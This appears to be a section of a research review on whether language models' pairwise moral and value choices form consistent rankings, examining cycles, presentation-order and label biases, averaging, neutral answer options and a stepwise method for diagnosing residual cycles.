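None of Gemini's 12 sets passed the random utility test, but its pooled choices did. Wasson and colleagues call this an aggregation artefact, meaning a pattern that averaging creates. They point out that pooling can make choices pass the test even when individual sets fail, but if every set passes, the pooled choices must pass too. This is because an average of mixtures of rankings is itself a mixture of rankings.

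Weak stochastic transitivity has no such guarantee, and averaging two rankings can produce a cycle. The following example is theirs, with the options renamed.

| Set | P(A, B) | P(B, C) | P(A, C) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | A, B, C |
| Second | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 | B, C, A |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Cycle |

The paper's claim that the pooled rankings matched no individual choice set holds for three of the four models that passed. The exception is GPT-5.2, whose pooled ranking is identical to the one it gave in the fourth block, in both orders.

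The main difficulty is that the pooled average cancels out presentation order, which is irrelevant, but also combines blocks that contain different wrongs. A model may have good reason to treat killing stray cats as worse than vandalising a courthouse, but hitting a pupil's hand with a ruler as less bad than disrespecting a judge. Pooling hides these differences as well as the order effects.

Severity may also explain part of the agreement between the models. In every block, people had rated the physical care violation 0.8 to 1.3 points more wrong than the loyalty violation. A model that responded only to severity would therefore tend to put physical care above loyalty.

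The pooled results also count against a simple recording error as the cause of the near-reversals. With such an error, pooling would average each correct probability with a mirrored one, so most of the moral content would cancel. Llama's pooled choices fit that pattern, but Gemini's pooled ranking matches GPT-5.2's, and Grok's is close to it. A real order effect that cancels in the average explains the Gemini and Grok results more naturally.

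Averaging each block over the two orders alone would show which cycles are spurious, but Wasson and colleagues do not report that average. The published rankings are still enough to rule out a cycle in some cases. If a model picks the same wrong in both orders, the averaged choice is also that wrong. In eight of the nine cases with identical or similar rankings, the only verdicts that changed with order were between neighbours in the ranking, and no wrong was involved in more than one change. The averaged choices in those eight must therefore form a ranking, whichever way the changed pairs come out. In the ninth, DeepSeek's first block, the averaged choices could still contain a cycle.

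The second block is the most interesting place to look for a residual cycle. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek each had exactly one cyclic triad there in both orders, and it involved the same three acts:

- **Authority:** a staff member talks loudly and interrupts the mayor's speech.
- **Emotional care:** a boy tells a woman that she looks just like her overweight bulldog.
- **Loyalty:** a former US general says publicly that he would never buy an American product.

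If the cycle ran in the same direction in both presentation orders, it would remain after averaging over order. If it ran in opposite directions, all three verdicts changed with the order. The direction is unclear from the published list of principles, but the choice probabilities would show it.

In the remaining cases, including all five near-reversals, the outcome depends on how strongly the model favoured each option in each order. Even a consistent average would be open to dispute, because Chawla and colleagues argue that averaged choices can conceal several different rankings within one model.

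## What remains after balancing

Chawla and colleagues make the most detailed case that some inconsistency in moral choices remains after balancing. They argue that a model can hold several rankings at once, each consistent on its own, and that transitivity fails when a researcher combines answers drawn from different rankings. If they are right, a residual cycle could come from a model that has several moral rankings rather than none.

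Researchers asked seven open-weight models which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice. The 50 characters came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about self-driving cars, and differed in features such as age, sex, occupation and whether they were crossing legally. Each of the 1,225 pairs appeared in both orders and in four wordings, with two random letters as labels. Some wordings gave the model a role to play, but all four asked whom to sacrifice, so the study did not balance polarity.

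### The test of strong transitivity

Chawla and colleagues tested strong stochastic transitivity, which requires the comparison between the highest- and lowest-ranked characters in a triad to be at least as decisive as the other two comparisons. They ranked the characters in each triad by how often each won across all comparisons, then measured how far the highest-versus-lowest comparison fell short. Suppose the ranking is A, B, C, and P(A, B) is the probability that the model chooses A over B. If P(A, B) is 0.7, P(B, C) is 0.8 and P(A, C) is 0.6, the shortfall is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

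Sampling noise alone produces some shortfalls. To estimate how large these would be, the researchers fitted a curve that predicted each choice probability from the difference between the two characters' overall win rates, then simulated 1,000 datasets from it with the same number of answers per pair. The real shortfalls were significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every combination of model and task. The tasks included three non-moral ones, on jokes, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes.

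A language model can fail this test and still have a single scale of wrongness, if its judgments of some wrongs are noisier than its judgments of others. Mazeika and colleagues allow for this by giving each outcome an average utility and its own variance. If A, B and C have an average wrongness of 3, 2 and 1, with a variance of 0.1 for A and B but 9 for C, their formula gives 0.99 for A over B, 0.63 for B over C and 0.75 for A over C. The ranking is A, B, C, but strong transitivity fails because 0.75 is less than 0.99. The test rules out only utility models in which every option is equally noisy, although Chawla and colleagues count this one among those it rules out.

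### Several rankings in one model

Several rankings can produce a cycle. Suppose a model draws one of three rankings at random each time it answers. One puts physical harm first, one disloyalty and one sacrilege. As before, A is injuring a passer-by, B is betraying a friend and C is defacing a shrine.

| Ranking drawn | A against B | B against C | C against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
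| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Majority | A, two thirds | B, two thirds | C, two thirds |

The majority choices form a cycle, although every single answer comes from a consistent ranking. Condorcet described the same paradox for elections in 1785.

This explanation works only for fairly weak cycles. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so in any mixture of rankings the three probabilities around the cycle add up to at most 2. Wasson and colleagues give an equivalent inequality. The cycle in the table reaches this limit, and a cycle with a probability of 0.7 at each step would exceed it.

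Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five rankings to each model's answers, with random noise around each ranking. They calculated an effective number of rankings, which is 1 if a single ranking has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads across more rankings. The table compares this number for the moral task with the average shortfall above the noise baseline.

| Model | Excess shortfall, percentage points | Effective number of rankings |
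|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 7.8 | 4.9 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 9.2 | 2.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8.6 | 1.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.3 | 1.0 |

The estimate of five rankings is the least certain, because the method recovered five rankings less reliably than smaller numbers in simulations. The fit for Qwen 2.5 also converged poorly.

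A single ranking was enough to describe Gemma 4 31B's choices, with children and pregnant women ranked high and executives and criminals ranked low. In the human data, a similar ranking had 59 per cent of the weight, and one with law-abiding, high-status people ranked high had another 26 per cent.

The mixture usually predicted the choices in held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking, with some of the largest gains on the moral task. This is evidence of structure that a single ranking misses, but it does not show that the structure comes from competing moral views. On the population task, two of DeepSeek-R1's fitted rankings put Denver third among 50 cities, while its main one put Denver 41st. Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion, and a model's moral choices could reflect the same kind of confusion.

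The table is also evidence against a mixture of several rankings as the main cause of the violations. Gemma 4 has a larger excess than GPT-OSS, although it needed one ranking and GPT-OSS needed nearly four. Across the seven models, the two columns have a slightly negative rank correlation (−0.2). Seven models are too few to establish a trend, and the size of the violations also depends on how much the rankings differ. But something other than a mixture must explain Gemma 4's violations.

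Wasson and colleagues found a similar pattern in moral choices, where only 13 of 60 sets fitted any mixture of rankings. But each set came from a single presentation order, so position effects may have caused some of the failures.

### Whether order explains the violations

Chawla and colleagues tried to rule out order effects by repeating their test within each combination of wording and order. Every model still showed excess violations in all eight combinations. The shortfalls in the table are the medians of those results.

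But fixing the order leaves the position effect in every answer. In each fixed-order analysis, the character listed earlier in the dataset always came first, or always came second. If the content differences among three characters, A, B and C in list order, fit a scale, then the leads of A over B, B over C and C over A add up to 0. When the earlier-listed character comes first, a bonus of p for the first slot adds p to each of the first two leads and subtracts p from the third, so the total becomes p. In the opposite order, it becomes −p. A position effect would therefore disturb both orders about equally, as would a genuine violation.

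The main analysis pools the two orders, which is better, but as shown earlier, pooled answers can still violate strong transitivity if the position term differs between pairs. A content difference of 2 with a position term of 5 gives an average choice probability of 0.52, lower than the 0.73 for a content difference of 1 with no position term. Position terms varied this much within one model in Buchanan and Foster's investment choices.

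Uneven position effects might also explain some of the mixture model's success. If position decides a pair, the answers pooled across both orders split almost evenly, and two rankings that disagree about the pair would predict the same split. Fitting the mixture separately to each order would help distinguish the two explanations, because a model that draws from several rankings should draw from them in the same proportions whichever character comes first.

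The most direct test is to check whether preferences averaged over both orders satisfy weak stochastic transitivity. If the content differences fit a scale, position effects cannot create a cycle among these averages. Chawla and colleagues describe this average in an appendix and list weak transitivity among their measures, but the results they publish there cover only the fixed orders and stricter conditions. Their existing data should be enough to run the test.

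Their GPT-OSS example of the athlete, the executive and the old woman is a cycle in the pooled answers, so it is better evidence of a residual cycle than any of the shortfalls. However, it is one of 19,600 triads, picked for illustration, and they tested the data as a whole, not this triad by itself.

### Letters that stay with an option

The published algorithm draws two random letters as labels for each pair of characters once, before going through the question wordings and orders. If each character kept its letter throughout, as this suggests, swapping the order did not cancel the model's preference for one letter over the other.

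Suppose that, without label bias, A leads B by 0.3 in log-odds, B leads C by 0.3, and A leads C by 0.6. If a bias toward C's letter adds 0.8 to C in the comparison of A and C, then C beats A by 0.2, with a probability of 0.55, and the three verdicts form a cycle. The cycle would appear in both orders and all four wordings, and repeating the comparisons would not remove it.

Assigning letters at random prevents a label effect from favouring the same character across the whole study, but each comparison keeps any bias its letters introduced. Drawing new letters for every question, or swapping them within each pair, would fix this. Chawla and colleagues mention a check within fixed labels but did not run it. Until someone runs it, a label effect remains a possible cause of both the GPT-OSS cycle and the violations in Gemma 4.

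Outside ethics, there is little evidence that cycles remain after balancing. Xu and colleagues found one cycle among the 217 triads in which every winner stayed the same after the order swap.

### The argument for averaging

If the averages do form a ranking, researchers usually treat it as the model's preference. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Which wrong comes first has no bearing on which is worse.
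2. Swapping the wrongs reverses the contribution of position and changes nothing else.
3. What remains after averaging is stable across other ways of asking, so it reflects the model and not the prompt.

Step 1 is hard to dispute when each description makes sense on its own. Step 2 is weaker than it looks, because a researcher can split any two log-odds into a content difference and a position term, whether or not the model's choice has these two separate parts. A model might judge the second wrong by comparison with the first, so that a theft seems trivial after an assault but serious when it comes first. The average would then combine two different readings of the theft. Researchers can test step 3 with experiments.

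Mazeika and colleagues provide the main evidence for step 3. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. For most experiments they collected ten answers to each prompt at temperature 1. When they pooled the answers from both orders, the largest models had a cycle rate below 1 per cent, as noted earlier.

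The researchers also checked whether the format affected the utilities they fitted to these choices. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated when the labels changed from A and B to pairs such as Red and Blue or One and Two. The same was true when the researchers translated the questions into six other languages or added typing errors.

These results are good evidence that the averages reflect something stable in the models, but they are weaker evidence about close moral comparisons. Many pairs are easy to compare because the outcomes are as different as a kayak and an asteroid, so a model could have few cycles and highly correlated utilities even if its verdicts on near-ties kept changing. The rewordings that Mazeika and colleagues give as examples all ask which option the model favours, so they do not test polarity.

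### Order effects as a sign of indifference

In an appendix, Mazeika and colleagues argue that order effects are meaningful. When GPT-4o had no firm preference, it often answered "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". They suggest that a model expresses indifference this way when the prompt forces it to choose. If so, averaging the two orders would be the correct way to read its answers, because it turns "always A" into an even split.

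One example is a choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o picked the car in both orders when the sum was $1,000 and the money in both orders when it was $10,000. At $3,000, it answered "A" in both orders.

A slight preference would produce the same answers. Suppose the model values the car at $4,000, the log-odds of choosing the money are 2 × ln(sum/4,000), and the label A adds 1.5 to the log-odds of whichever option has it. At $3,000, the model prefers the car by only about 0.6, less than the label's bonus, so its more likely answer is "A" in both orders. At $10,000 and $1,000, the preference is larger than the bonus, so the model is more likely to choose the same option in both orders.

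In this example, the model would favour "A" in both orders for any sum between about $1,900 and $8,500. If it prefers $8,000 to $2,000, it cannot be exactly indifferent between the car and both of those sums. Always answering "A" shows that the content difference is smaller than the bonus, but not that it is zero. The fragile preferences that Yin and colleagues found are real cases of this kind.

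Mazeika and colleagues also cite evidence that utility models predicted held-out choices much better when the researchers averaged over both orders. This supports averaging, but not the indifference explanation in particular. Averaging removes the position effect whether the model is indifferent or has a preference that the position effect hides, so the fit should improve in both cases.

### Making one option better

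Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether averaged preferences carry over to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, and A+ is an improved version of A, the model should also prefer A+ to B. They took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues and had Claude Opus 4.6 write weaker and stronger versions, giving seven versions of each outcome. Of the 146 resulting sets, 100 passed checks that the versions ran from least to most desirable.

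The models compared every version with 30 other outcomes, giving ten answers in each order at temperature 0. For each set and comparison outcome, the seven pooled win rates form a curve that should never fall as the version improves. The table shows the percentage of curves that met this condition.

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25 | 58 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54 | 74 |
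| GPT-5.4 | 41 | 59 |

Reasoning helped at every size, but the largest model did not do best in either column. Ajavi and colleagues conclude that earlier work may have overstated how coherent models' values are.

However, the models' choices form cycles less often than the failures suggest. A curve fails if the win rate drops even slightly, such as from 0.50 to 0.45. For a cycle, the model has to prefer A to B but B to A+, so the win rate has to fall from above one half to below it. A drop from 0.9 to 0.8 violates strong transitivity but leaves the ranking unchanged.

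Position effects can also cause some of the drops, even after the two orders are pooled. At temperature 0, a version scores 1 if it wins in both orders and 0.5 if position decides the answer. If the content difference rises from 1 to 2 but the position term rises from 0.5 to 3, the score falls from 1 to 0.5 although the model's preference for the better version is stronger. Counting only the curves that fall from above 0.5 to below it would show how many of the failures are cycles.

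### A neutral answer

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) challenges the use of forced choice. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on nationality. Khan and colleagues asked the same model to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, presenting every pair of 11 countries in both orders.

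GPT-4o favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option. On a five-point scale that included one, it answered "No preference" in every comparison, so all 11 countries received the same score. The neutral option removed a hierarchy that counterbalancing had not. A ranking of wrongs that remains after balancing may likewise exist only because the model had to choose.

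One reply is that a neutral option introduces its own bias. GPT-4o's training may have taught it to say that all lives are equal, and "No preference" is the obvious way to say so. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare abstract values such as truthfulness and privacy, and allowed them to answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". The share of neutral answers ranged from 48 to 100 per cent. If a model gives a neutral answer to every comparison, its answers provide little information about any particular pair.

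The two studies of nationality also asked different questions. Khan and colleagues always compared one life with another, while Mazeika and colleagues varied the numbers and worked out how many lives from one country the model would trade for one from another. A useful test would offer the neutral option when the numbers differ. If GPT-4o still had no preference between saving one person from one country and ten from another, its neutrality would look more like a refusal to compare than a judgment that the options are equal.

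Khan and colleagues say that their findings do not make such evaluations fundamentally invalid. The findings do show that a forced choice can make a model look partial when it would otherwise give a neutral answer, and that asking in both orders does not prevent this.

Mahajan and colleagues ranked 16 values from each model's abstract comparisons and compared this ranking with the one implied by its forced choices in concrete dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could answer neutrally in the abstract comparisons and those neutral answers were excluded. The preferences a model states when it can answer neutrally therefore seem to predict its other choices better than those it states only when forced to choose. When the models could also answer neutrally in the dilemmas, many of the correlations fell to around zero or below, because too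 few definite choices remained to give a reliable ranking.

A researcher studying cycles can follow the forced choice with a question that includes a neutral option. If the model has no preference in one of the three comparisons, the forced answers may still form a cycle, but that step does not reflect a preference.

Some procedures combine the neutral option with an order swap. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), a judge model compares two solutions in both orders and may answer that it has no preference. If its verdicts in the two orders differ, the winner is chosen at random. Random winners may be acceptable for selecting a good solution, but they can create new cycles, so a study of moral rankings should record the disagreement as a tie.

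### One order or the average

Another objection is that no user receives the average. Someone who asks a model which of two wrongs is worse puts them in one order and gets one answer. An average of 52 per cent can come from a model that nearly always gives the same answer within each order but reverses it when the order changes, picking A 99 per cent of the time in one and 5 per cent in the other. It can also come from a model that is close to chance in both orders, picking A 52 per cent of the time in each.

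The difference matters most when many questions share the same layout. If a hospital's software always lists the options alphabetically, the position effect favours the same options every time and doesn't average out, so the form's designer may unknowingly determine the outcome of close cases.

Averaging across the two orders can be misleading, as in Wasson and colleagues' pooled rankings, which hid large reversals between the orders. It can even create a cycle if the model follows one ranking in the first order and a different one in the second. Such a cycle doesn't exist in either order alone, so it would be odd to attribute it to the model's moral views without further evidence.

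Defenders of averaging can reply that the average estimates how the model weighs two wrongs when position favors neither, even if no single answer shows this directly. Similarly, someone who knows that a bathroom scale reads two kilos too high can work out the right weight, though the scale never shows it. The best support for this reply is that other methods give similar results. In Huang's experiments, balanced yes-or-no answers agreed well with free-text choices, which had no answer code to bias them.

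The reply works for clear preferences, on which different methods tend to agree, but it is much weaker for close ones. When a model leans heavily towards A in one order and heavily towards B in the other, the average is a small difference between two large numbers, and a modest change in either could reverse the result. Researchers should therefore publish the average, which is better for testing whether the model has a ranking, alongside the results for each order, which better indicate what a user will be told.

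### Classifying an observed cycle

Suppose that a model picks A over B, B over C and C over A in one form of the questions. A researcher can look for the cause in five steps, keeping each feature balanced once it has been tested:

1. Noise: ask the same three questions again in the same form, with enough new answers to settle each comparison. If the cycle disappears, sampling noise explains it. This step is unnecessary for token probabilities.
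2. Order: ask each question in both orders and average the log-odds. If the cycle disappears, it came from position, or from a label that stayed with the slot.
3. Label: exchange the labels within each order and average again. If the cycle disappears only now, it came from labels that stayed with the options.
4. Polarity: ask which wrong is better as well as which is worse, reverse-code the answers and average again. If the cycle disappears, it came from the wording.
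5. Residual: if the cycle is still there, test whether sampling noise could explain the averaged verdicts. If it could not, the cycle is residual.

Step 1 calls for new answers because researchers usually find a cycle by searching many triads, and some will look cyclic by chance. With about 100 answers, a choice probability of 0.6 is two standard errors above one half. A probability of 0.55 requires about 400 answers to be that far above one half. All three preferences in the cycle must appear in the new answers.

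The next table shows four invented triads at steps 2 to 4. Each cell gives the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A. A triad is a cycle if all three log-odds have the same sign.

| First form | Orders balanced | Labels balanced | Wordings balanced | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, −2 | 1, 1, −2 | Order |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, −0.6 | 0.3, 0.3, −0.6 | Label |
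| 1, 6, 3 | 1, 6, 3 | 1, 6, 3 | 1, 1, −2 | Polarity |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | Residual |

If the first option always carries the label "1", step 2 removes the position and label effects together. To find out which one caused the cycle, the researcher can return to the original order and balance only the labels. If the cycle remains, it came from position. If it disappears, the label was necessary, but position may have contributed, because two effects that are each too weak to create a cycle alone can create one together. In that case, balancing either one removes the cycle.

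Three pairs in eight forms make only 24 different questions, so it is easiest to ask them all at once, in mixed order, and analyze the same data at each step.

A cycle that remains after balancing needs further checks. The probabilities in the last row of the table are about 0.60, 0.62 and 0.65. Their sum is 1.87, below the limit of 2, so several coexisting rankings could explain the cycle. A sum reliably above 2 would rule that out. The researcher can also offer a neutral answer, to see whether the model stands by all three verdicts, and describe the same wrongs in different words. If the cycle disappears with the new wording, it depended on the descriptions rather than the wrongs themselves.
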